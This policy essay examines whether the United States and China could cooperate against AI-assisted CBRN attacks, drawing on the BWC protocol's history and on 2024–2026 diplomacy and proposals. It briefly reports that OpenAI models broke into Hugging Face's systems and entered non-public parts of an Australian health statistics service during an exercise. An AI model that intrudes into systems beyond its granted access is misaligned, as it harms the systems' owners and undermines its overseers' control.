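The risks of cooperation also depend on what governments do together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four kinds of technical work against four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

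| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Revealed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts in question | Possible, for example when inspectors enter a data centre | Hidden flaws that let a state fake compliance |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Low | Minimal | Low if the parties leave out national security details | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
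| Shared computers and software | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Depends on the system | Misuse of computing power, hidden flaws |
| Testing of models | Mostly indirect | Better methods for getting the most out of a model | High for subjects such as cyberattacks | Depends on how much access the testers share |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and shared protocols suit rivals better than shared infrastructure or joint testing. They name CBRN testing as an area where cooperation could leak national security information. Castro's proposal for shared adversarial testing therefore looks harder to carry out for biological weapons than his proposal for incident reports. A good test could even help a hostile government train a model for weapons work by giving it a score to aim for.

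This does not rule out cooperation on CBRN threats, because Bucknall and colleagues define cooperation to include both collaboration, in which states work on something together, and coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. The United States and China could each require safeguards against biological misuse and test them at home, without sharing a laboratory or exchanging test questions.

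The Cold War offers encouraging precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The later Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. By agreeing in advance how much the other side could see, members limited what they had to reveal as proof.

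### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The strongest objection to the shared-interest argument is that some governments may want these weapons themselves. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so their value to a state is not obvious, but Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that a state may pursue them for reasons including security, prestige and the survival of its regime, and that its intentions can change as those goals do. The long effort to set up inspections under the BWC shows how suspicions about other states' intentions affect negotiations.

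The convention left its members to police one another. A state with evidence of cheating could call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations on anything stronger because it thought an international body could not verify compliance. President Clinton's administration shared that doubt but hoped more openness would still deter cheating. In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a protocol, an additional binding agreement, and talks began the next year.

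Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the members doomed the talks at the start by giving every group what it asked for. Western countries wanted to strengthen compliance, Russia wanted definitions, and developing countries wanted help with biotechnology. Since the talks ran on consensus, each group could hold up the others.

The Russian demand concerned the convention's central rule, which bans biological work according to its purpose. Russia proposed quantities of pathogens that a laboratory could hold without suspicion, although even a small culture can start a weapons programme. American officials suspected that Russia was protecting work inherited from the Soviet Union. When Russia asked for definitions of terms such as "biological weapon", a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention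 only because it did not understand the words.

Ward notes that American government reports in the 1990s raised concerns about China and Iran as well as Russia. Those suspicions are not evidence about what China or Iran is doing now, but they meant that Western negotiators were designing inspections with countries they thought had something to hide.

Developing countries argued instead that Western export controls violated Article X of the convention, which promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a proposal that would have obliged exporters to approve a sale once the buyer gave assurances of peaceful use. A government that still refused might have had to justify its refusal to a panel of experts, perhaps by revealing its intelligence sources. The proposal would also have abolished the Australia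 Group, in which mainly Western countries coordinate controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons.

Ward treats the complaint largely as cover for countries that wanted the technology for weapons. That may have been true of some, but a poor country without a weapons programme also has good reason to object when richer countries decide which equipment it may buy. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each member still decides for itself what the article requires. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members were still divided over transfer controls in August 2026.

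The same objection applies to rules on AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic does not offer its models there. Chinese officials who hear an American proposal to keep powerful biological AI away from dangerous users may reasonably ask whether those users include their own universities.

### The collapse of 2001

On 30 March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text that kept inspections but largely avoided the demands on definitions and export controls. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the earlier text and its unresolved disputes. Russia and China objected to investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

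The United States rejected the text on 25 July. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the country could not support it "even with changes". In his statement, published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), he estimated that the United States alone had thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and said that no list of them could stay accurate. He argued that inspectors would be very unlikely to find anything at a guilty laboratory, but could learn trade secrets or details of biological defences at an innocent one.

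Most other countries accepted that risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* explains that they thought the draft flawed but reasonable, and that Tóth saw no point in continuing without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. The last session ended in failure in the early hours of 18 August, according to Rissanen's *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001). In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the uproar led members to suspend their review conference, according to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

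Ward thinks the protocol would have failed anyway. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that did not support it. They also quote Elisa Harris, a former Clinton administration official, who wrote that the administration would have "embraced" it.

Both accounts can be right. Ward had his own delegation's record to defend, but the May statement shows that several important countries were far from satisfied. By July, expressing support also carried little risk for them, because reports since April had suggested that the United States would reject the protocol. The American decision ended the talks. Without it, the members might have agreed on a protocol, though one strong enough to catch a determined cheat was much less likely.

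According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), members broke a 21-year deadlock in 2022 by putting verification back on the agenda. The working group they created was due to finish in December 2026.

### Chemical inspections and post-Cold War cooperation

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rival states can accept inspectors when there are identifiable plants to inspect. Mahley explained that only a limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and that they need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Governments can declare all these plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself.

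Biology has no such bottleneck. Drawing on work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Ward adds that a state does not need a stockpile, because it could make weapons in ordinary production facilities once it decided to attack.

Chemical weapons inspectors are better at checking what a government declares than at finding what it hides. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. But investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013.

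An AI data centre, like a chemical plant, is large and uses a lot of power, and inspectors can count the chips it depends on. A finished model is more like a microbial culture because it is easy to copy and move. Inspectors could therefore check how much computing power a country has more easily than they could find out who has a copy of a dangerous model.

Cooperative threat reduction, the American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons, is a closer precedent for work against terrorism. Congress started it in 1991 after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed it. The United States paid to destroy missiles and bombers and to protect nuclear material better, and a related effort gave weapons scientists civilian work. In Kazakhstan, the United States helped dismantle a huge Soviet anthrax factory.

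Russia and the United States could agree that criminals should not steal a warhead without trusting each other's armed forces. Their joint work on weapons security continued for two decades, even though Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the Americans. But Russia was poor in the 1990s, and the United States paid for the work. China is wealthy and has its own AI experts, so the United States has much less to offer it.

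The programme also became a source of suspicion. Russia ended most of the nuclear security work after it annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2022 it accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, some of which had received American help to secure dangerous pathogens.

### How rivalry breeds suspicion

Paxton explains such reactions using the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders respond less to objective facts than to how they interpret ambiguous signals. They tend to assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one field spreads to others.

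American politicians and executives say the United States must stay ahead in AI and keep China from sharing the gains. Some prominent people also put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10–25%. A Chinese official who hears both messages could conclude that a rival wants sole control of something potentially fatal. Paxton suggests that China might then also grow more suspicious of American intentions on biological weapons, even if nothing had changed in American laboratories. Each side's precautions would look threatening to the other, a pattern political scientists call the security dilemma.

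Paxton presents this as a possibility, but it is plausible in biology because research on defences against a pathogen often involves the pathogen itself, and governments keep some of the work secret. Mahley told the other delegations in 2001 that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country at the talks, and gave this as a reason to limit inspections, though a suspicious rival could see the size of the programme as a reason to demand them.

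Monitoring may not remove the suspicion either. Daley warns that better AI makes inspectors' data more revealing, so the inspected state will release less of it. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more. In the invented example, the cost of proof would rise gradually toward 0.7 as each side's analysts improved.

Rival states can still reach agreements. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, found that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Washington shared permissive action links, which guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, in some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

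### Terrorists

Rival states share an interest in preventing CBRN attacks by terrorists, especially attacks that use contagious diseases. No major power would benefit from a pandemic started by a small group, and a state that cheated on safeguards would hurt itself.

Safeguards should also be fairly easy to prove, because outsiders can check many of them. American testers already examine Chinese open-weight models without China's help. Closed American models are harder for Chinese testers to check, because the developer may block them and could see their questions if it gave them access. Neither side can check a rival's unreleased models this way, but terrorists are unlikely to have those unless they steal them.

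The burden of safeguards could be a bigger problem than the burden of providing proof. The example assumed that safeguards would set both states back by 0.3, but China might lose more because so many of its companies' models are open-weight, which lets users remove the safeguards. An effective rule might require a Chinese company to leave out some abilities or not release the model at all. If China lost more than 1 as a result, cooperating would leave it worse off than doing nothing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists business models among the differences the two countries bring to their talks.

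Progress may still be slow. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot deliver agreement on red lines for subjects such as biosecurity. But a government can act before there is such an agreement if it thinks its rival will probably do the same.

### States

The argument for a shared interest mostly fails for weapons that governments may want for themselves. Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." A state with a secret programme could sincerely support strict safeguards on commercial chatbots but exempt its own laboratories, which could use a model with no safeguards. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) provides no inspectors to find out.

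AI might also make such programmes harder to discover. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the huge Soviet programme from scientists who defected. If AI allowed a smaller staff to do the same work, fewer people could reveal it.

Governments can still deter one another through intelligence work, good defences against disease and the threat of retaliation, none of which depends on a shared interest. An agreement on terrorism would probably have to exclude military laboratories, as Russia and the United States did in the 1990s, so its supporters should not present it as a check on those laboratories.

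## 2024 to 2026: what governments have agreed about AI and weapons

The United States and China share an interest in keeping AI-assisted weapons from terrorists, but by early December 2026 they had not published any agreement on the subject. They had agreed to talk about AI, to tell each other about AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Larger groups of states had produced declarations, a scientific panel and a new organisation led by China. Hardly any of this concerned CBRN weapons, and much of it had only been announced.

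### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology. The two sides issued separate accounts of the meeting and held no second round before Biden left office.

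The United States and China found it easier to agree at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. In March 2024 China backed an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions leave out military uses.

On 16 November 2024, with two months left in office, Biden met Xi in Lima, and they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had already made that commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China to match it. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, which gives it more weight than most summit remarks. But nobody can check whether they follow it, because an inspector would have to examine the systems that control a country's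 missiles, which no nuclear power would allow.

The Lima statement covers who decides to launch existing weapons, whereas AI safety institutes that work on CBRN misuse study who can make or obtain a weapon. A government could leave every launch decision to humans and still let its companies release a model that helps any user make or obtain a pathogen. The statement therefore set a precedent for agreement on AI and weapons, but it did not address the risk of terrorists using AI to acquire them.

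### What China's own framework covers

Chinese officials worry that AI could help terrorists acquire weapons. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of their training data. A second version, published in September 2025, adds that a model can combine what it learned in training with documents it looks up later. It warns that extremists and terrorists could gain weapons knowledge this way, and that existing controls would stop working.

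Much the same fear led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. The framework is only guidance, however, and China's binding rules for chatbots, in force since August 2023, mostly cover content that the government considers illegal or politically harmful. Filtering the training data also doesn't prevent a model from picking up abilities from another model's answers.

Still, official documents in both the United States and China already describe the danger, so negotiators would not have to persuade each other that it exists.

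### The UN bodies and the New Delhi summit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can make rules, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. Their remit would seem to include a terrorist's misuse of a commercial chatbot but not a state's secret weapons programme.

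The Assembly had created the bodies by consensus, but in February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, became a co-chair (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The panel could therefore draw on a good deal of existing work on biological misuse.

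India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi the same month. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, but it endorsed this one, as did China, Britain and more than 80 others. The declaration was easy to endorse because it is voluntary and deals mainly with access to AI, economic growth and skills. Its short passage on security refers to industry-led measures and does not name CBRN weapons. Leading AI companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Such tests could reveal more gaps like those the Network had found in Kiswahili.

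Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright at the summit. American officials repeated that position in September.

### The Beijing summit and China's new organisation

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to restart government talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the governments had announced few details. Concern about AI had grown in both capitals since Anthropic released Mythos in April.

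Bessent's remark that month about a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists is the closest either government has come to promising joint work on CBRN misuse. But the texts the two governments issued in September mention neither terrorists nor weapons.

Some American supporters of the talks wanted them for reasons that had little to do with a common danger. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials who read her remarks would have had good reason to say little at the talks.

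In July 2026 China also launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. According to Roytburg, it began with 29 countries and no major Western democracies, and China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. That offer has obvious appeal for governments outside the Network, most of which cannot test frontier models and have no say in how American companies restrict them. But an organisation that exists to spread AI is not an obvious place to agree on limits, and it has no known programme on CBRN misuse.

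### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened a Security Council meeting about AI. Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, called it the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The speakers included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

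Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then work out how to verify one another's commitments, and after that create a global alert system. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for countries to quickly share incident reports.

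Taken literally, the proposed ban would change very little, because the BWC and Resolution 1540 already cover weapons made with AI. A ban that also specified what governments must require of AI companies, such as tests before release, would matter more but be much harder to negotiate. The simple version could still be worthwhile as an easy first success.

The governments' replies were far apart:

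- Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put control of AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.
- Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation.
- Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to hold AI back with a "new global governance structure", and offered to share the technology's benefits with allies.
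- Pakistan's foreign minister wanted human judgment and control over AI, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organisation, and Roytburg interprets the warning as a criticism of American chip export controls. Pakistan and other developing countries made the same argument about biotechnology in the BWC talks of the 1990s. A ban on AI-made biological weapons could run into the same dispute once someone proposed limiting which countries get the best biological models.

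Clément Delangue of Hugging Face raised a practical objection. When his staff tried to use closed American models to fight off the July intrusion, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Safeguards on biology could likewise obstruct vaccine developers. Delangue's company depends on open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed ones, so each of the three executives recommended rules that would suit his own business.

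The Council heard briefings but adopted nothing. It is still the only body that could bind every country quickly, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. Because of the veto, a binding text on AI and biological weapons would need both American and Chinese consent. Kratsios had ruled out new structures but not a resolution that created none, though nobody appears to have drafted such a resolution.

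### An agreement to report incidents

The American and Chinese governments had started talking before the Council's meeting. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York earlier that week, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

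Trump sounded quite different in public. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before receiving Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi then said that AI must always remain under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) put this contrast in its headline.

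*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the US and Chinese leaders had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. Within hours, the White House published a fact sheet committing the two countries to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's government confirmed both commitments the next day.

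*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. The American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". The American text also uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses AI throughout. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If the governments' accounts differ even on the agreed name for the technology, the governments may well differ on what counts as an incident.

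Neither text defines one. Bessent's proposal had been about national security, but neither version uses that phrase. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign bank would surely count. It is less clear whether the United States would have to tell China that one of its companies had caught somebody seeking help with a pathogen. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline, which overstates how much has been agreed. Washington and Moscow's 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

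Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the talks, are in charge of economic policy. They discussed AI alongside tariffs, while Chinese access to American chips was also in dispute. People close to both leaders were therefore paying attention to AI, but either side could hold back on safety to get something else, and officials who know about weapons or model testing were not leading the talks.

Experts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). He saw the emphasis on contact between working-level officials as a sign that the governments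 wanted stability to depend less on their leaders' friendship. The two countries had also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the summit's results and technology competition among the unresolved questions.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

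Bessent described a more specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but might be allowed under the second.

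On paper, the Shenzhen understanding goes further than Lima because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. But its basis is weaker, since it relies on one minister's account rather than matching statements from both governments. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Like Lima, it also leaves a gap, because it governs how armed forces use AI but not what civilians can learn from it.

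The United States and China were still competing over AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In the interview, Bessent called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit. Their joint declaration repeats Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report for Reuters that the three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date. This is a commitment by three major nuclear powers on one part of CBRN, and China has long resisted nuclear talks with the other two. But Reuters' *Trump,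 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's view that the declaration sets no ambitious goals and forces nobody to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes it as UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and the 1985 statement on nuclear war, with no mention of AI.

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes still described the AI dialogue due in November as pending. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate session. Officials may have met in private, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the dialogue. The next chance for talks was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 and had tariffs and a trade truce to settle.

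### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC is the only forum devoted entirely to the weapons that AI may make easier to build. Trump offered American help with AI-assisted verification in September 2025, but the working group that BWC members created in 2022 had not agreed on any system when it met in Geneva in December 2026.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, sent the group a video message on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and a way to verify compliance. He also warned that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons.

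For AI, a scientific body might be the most useful of the three and the easiest to create. It would need no inspectors and could start by telling members what the best evidence shows, which most of them cannot find out for themselves. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has held discussions on the idea, ranging from scientific advice to practical tools (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). Members came close to creating both a scientific body and a cooperation mechanism in December 2024, but could not reach the consensus the group requires.

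*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and to equipment. The broader scope is sensible, since a terrorist might find crops an easier target than people, but it also gives each member more to object to, as in the talks that collapsed in 2001.

### Two governments or many

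| Outcome | Does it mention CBRN? | Does it bind anyone? | Role for an AI safety institute | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text | No | None announced | One round |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | None | Nobody can check |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–26 | Not by name; military AI excluded | No | None formal | Panel appointed |
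| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | None in the text | Depends on each signatory |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | No known programme | No known limits on models | None known | Launched |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | No | No | None announced | Staffing and procedures not public |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No | No | None | No explanation of how it works |
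| US-China-Russia declaration, November 2026 | Nuclear weapons | No | None | No date for talks |

Since 2024, the United States and China have made more specific promises to each other than any larger group has made. Two governments can agree on a communication channel in a week if their leaders want one, while the UN panel took about half a year to appoint and BWC negotiators have spent decades on verification. The United States and China also develop most of the leading models, so an agreement between them would cover much of the danger even if no other country joined.

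The promises between the United States and China are fragile. The Geneva talks ended after a single round, and the Trump administration started again with different officials and a different agenda. The incident channel depends on two leaders who describe AI policy in contradictory ways, and it could disappear in the next dispute over chips or Taiwan. UN bodies are slow, but they continue even if a president changes his mind. The UN set up its scientific panel even though the United States voted against it.

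Larger groups of states also made the only binding rules on CBRN weapons, but they have not added any duty concerning AI models to those rules. Neither the multilateral nor the bilateral route has therefore produced a new commitment on CBRN misuse. The bilateral route's only advantage here is that it created a channel that governments might one day use to warn each other about such misuse.

The institutes' absence is harder to excuse than the lack of a treaty. The American centre has tested Chinese models, and in February 2025 China set up a rough counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing research bodies. Staff at either could help judge whether an alert about a model was serious. Yet the White House spent the autumn drawing the centre's leaders closer to itself, and neither government has said that these experts will have a role in the dialogue or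 the channel.

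## Measures governments could agree on

In 2026, the United States and China made no promise about AI-assisted CBRN attacks, but officials, companies and researchers have proposed measures that would help prevent them. Seven of these measures are specific enough to judge, and they differ greatly in how many governments would need to take part and how much information those governments would need to share.

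INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* offers some evidence of what experts in rival countries would accept. It grew out of an unofficial dialogue among specialists from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Fifteen organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, endorsed its 20 recommendations. None of these organisations speaks for a government, and much of the document recommends only that governments "consider" a step. But the Chinese bodies would probably not have endorsed ideas that Beijing strongly opposed.

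### A declared ban on AI-assisted biological weapons

The BWC already covers weapons made with AI, so the ban Amodei suggested to the Security Council would add little to the law. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the convention prohibits everything within its scope unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This includes pathogens not yet discovered.

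A declaration could still clarify when creating a computer file that contains a pathogen's design, or training a model to produce such designs, counts as developing a weapon. This is less obvious because the convention was written for agents, toxins, weapons and equipment. Governments could agree that both count whenever the purpose is hostile, even if nobody has made anything yet.

BWC members could adopt this as a shared interpretation at their review conference in 2027, if every member consented, and then update their criminal laws. A few powers could issue it sooner as a joint statement, as Biden and Xi did in Lima on nuclear weapons. Neither route would require anyone to disclose anything, so neither would make a breach easier to detect. Paxton argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article that a state's intent forms in its long-term strategy rather than in the daily work of a laboratory.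 Evidence of cheating would still come mainly from defectors and intelligence agencies. AI companies' records are a new source, but Anthropic's September cases showed that investigators can seldom tell from them what the work was for.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an agreement on this subject "disconnected from reality". He thinks agreement requires a common sense of danger, like the one the Cuban missile crisis created, and that China and Russia do not seem willing to discuss AI's risks seriously. He also thinks every additional participant makes agreement harder, so he would keep the subject out of the UN. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will soon accept limits with inspections. They matter less for a declaration that requires nothing of its signatories, but such a declaration also does the least good.

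AI safety institutes could help governments word a statement on AI-assisted biological weapons. Biologists now use AI for so many routine tasks that the term "AI-assisted" hardly distinguishes one weapons programme from another. A careless statement might also imply that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had not covered such weapons before, so it should begin by saying that the convention already does. No government had published a draft by early December 2026.

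### Notification of serious incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September has no published procedure. One that worked for CBRN threats might run like this:

1. A company discovers a serious problem, such as the theft of a model with dangerous biological skills, and tells its own government.
2. A duty official compares the report with an agreed list of triggers.
3. If it matches one, the official sends the other government a short message about what kind of system is involved, when the problem began and whether it is over.
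4. The other government confirms receipt and asks for help if it needs any.
5. A fuller account follows once the facts are clear.

The hardest part is agreeing on what should trigger a report. Bessent described the channel as a way to report a serious incident involving either country's models. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an exercise in June 2026. That incident would qualify if it was serious enough, but it is unclear why the United States would tell China about it. For CBRN, sensible triggers would include a stolen model, a widely used model whose safeguards have stopped working, and a private group that appears to be preparing an attack.

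Other reporting rules already set time limits. The EU's code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models between 2 and 15 days to send a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. A convention adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster requires governments to report "forthwith" a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. A terrorist plot would need to be reported within hours.

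Governments can protect secrets more easily when warning each other of a safeguard failure than in joint testing, because the warning can leave out the user's request, the model's answer and the method that defeated the safeguards. The sender still has to admit a failure, perhaps before its own public knows, and the receiver may suspect a lie. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

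A government that stayed silent about a stolen model might never be caught. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but the theft of a model releases nothing that instruments abroad could detect. Others would find out only if a company, journalist or victim later published the date when officials learned of the theft.

The channel also suits some threats better than others. In several of Anthropic's September cases, the users worked for state institutions, so telling their government would have warned the suspects. The two countries have a more encouraging precedent for dealing with criminals and terrorists. Xinhua's list of summit results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which also includes the AI channel, records that their police had recently solved several cases together involving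 new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects. Police who can exchange names of people buying drug ingredients could do the same for people trying to obtain a pathogen.

INHR and CNAS recommend that each government name one official technical contact for AI and biological risks. CAISSI and UK AISI are obvious candidates in their countries. A week before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the coming dialogue to create a direct alert channel and share testing methods. By early December, neither government had named its contact.

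### Common danger thresholds and tests

A threshold is a commitment to take certain steps if a model is found to have a particular dangerous ability. To agree on one, governments would have to describe the ability, choose tests for it, decide what result counts as reaching the threshold, and decide what a company must then do. Most existing rules only describe the ability.

The EU has gone furthest. Its code of practice defines CBRN risk as the risk that a model will make attacks or accidents possible, for instance by making weapons much easier to design, obtain or use, or by increasing the harm they could do. Under the code, developers must look for this risk, test for it, decide whether it is acceptable and report to the AI Office before putting a model on the European market. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce such risks, and since August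 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, though Meta refused. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, but the law applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

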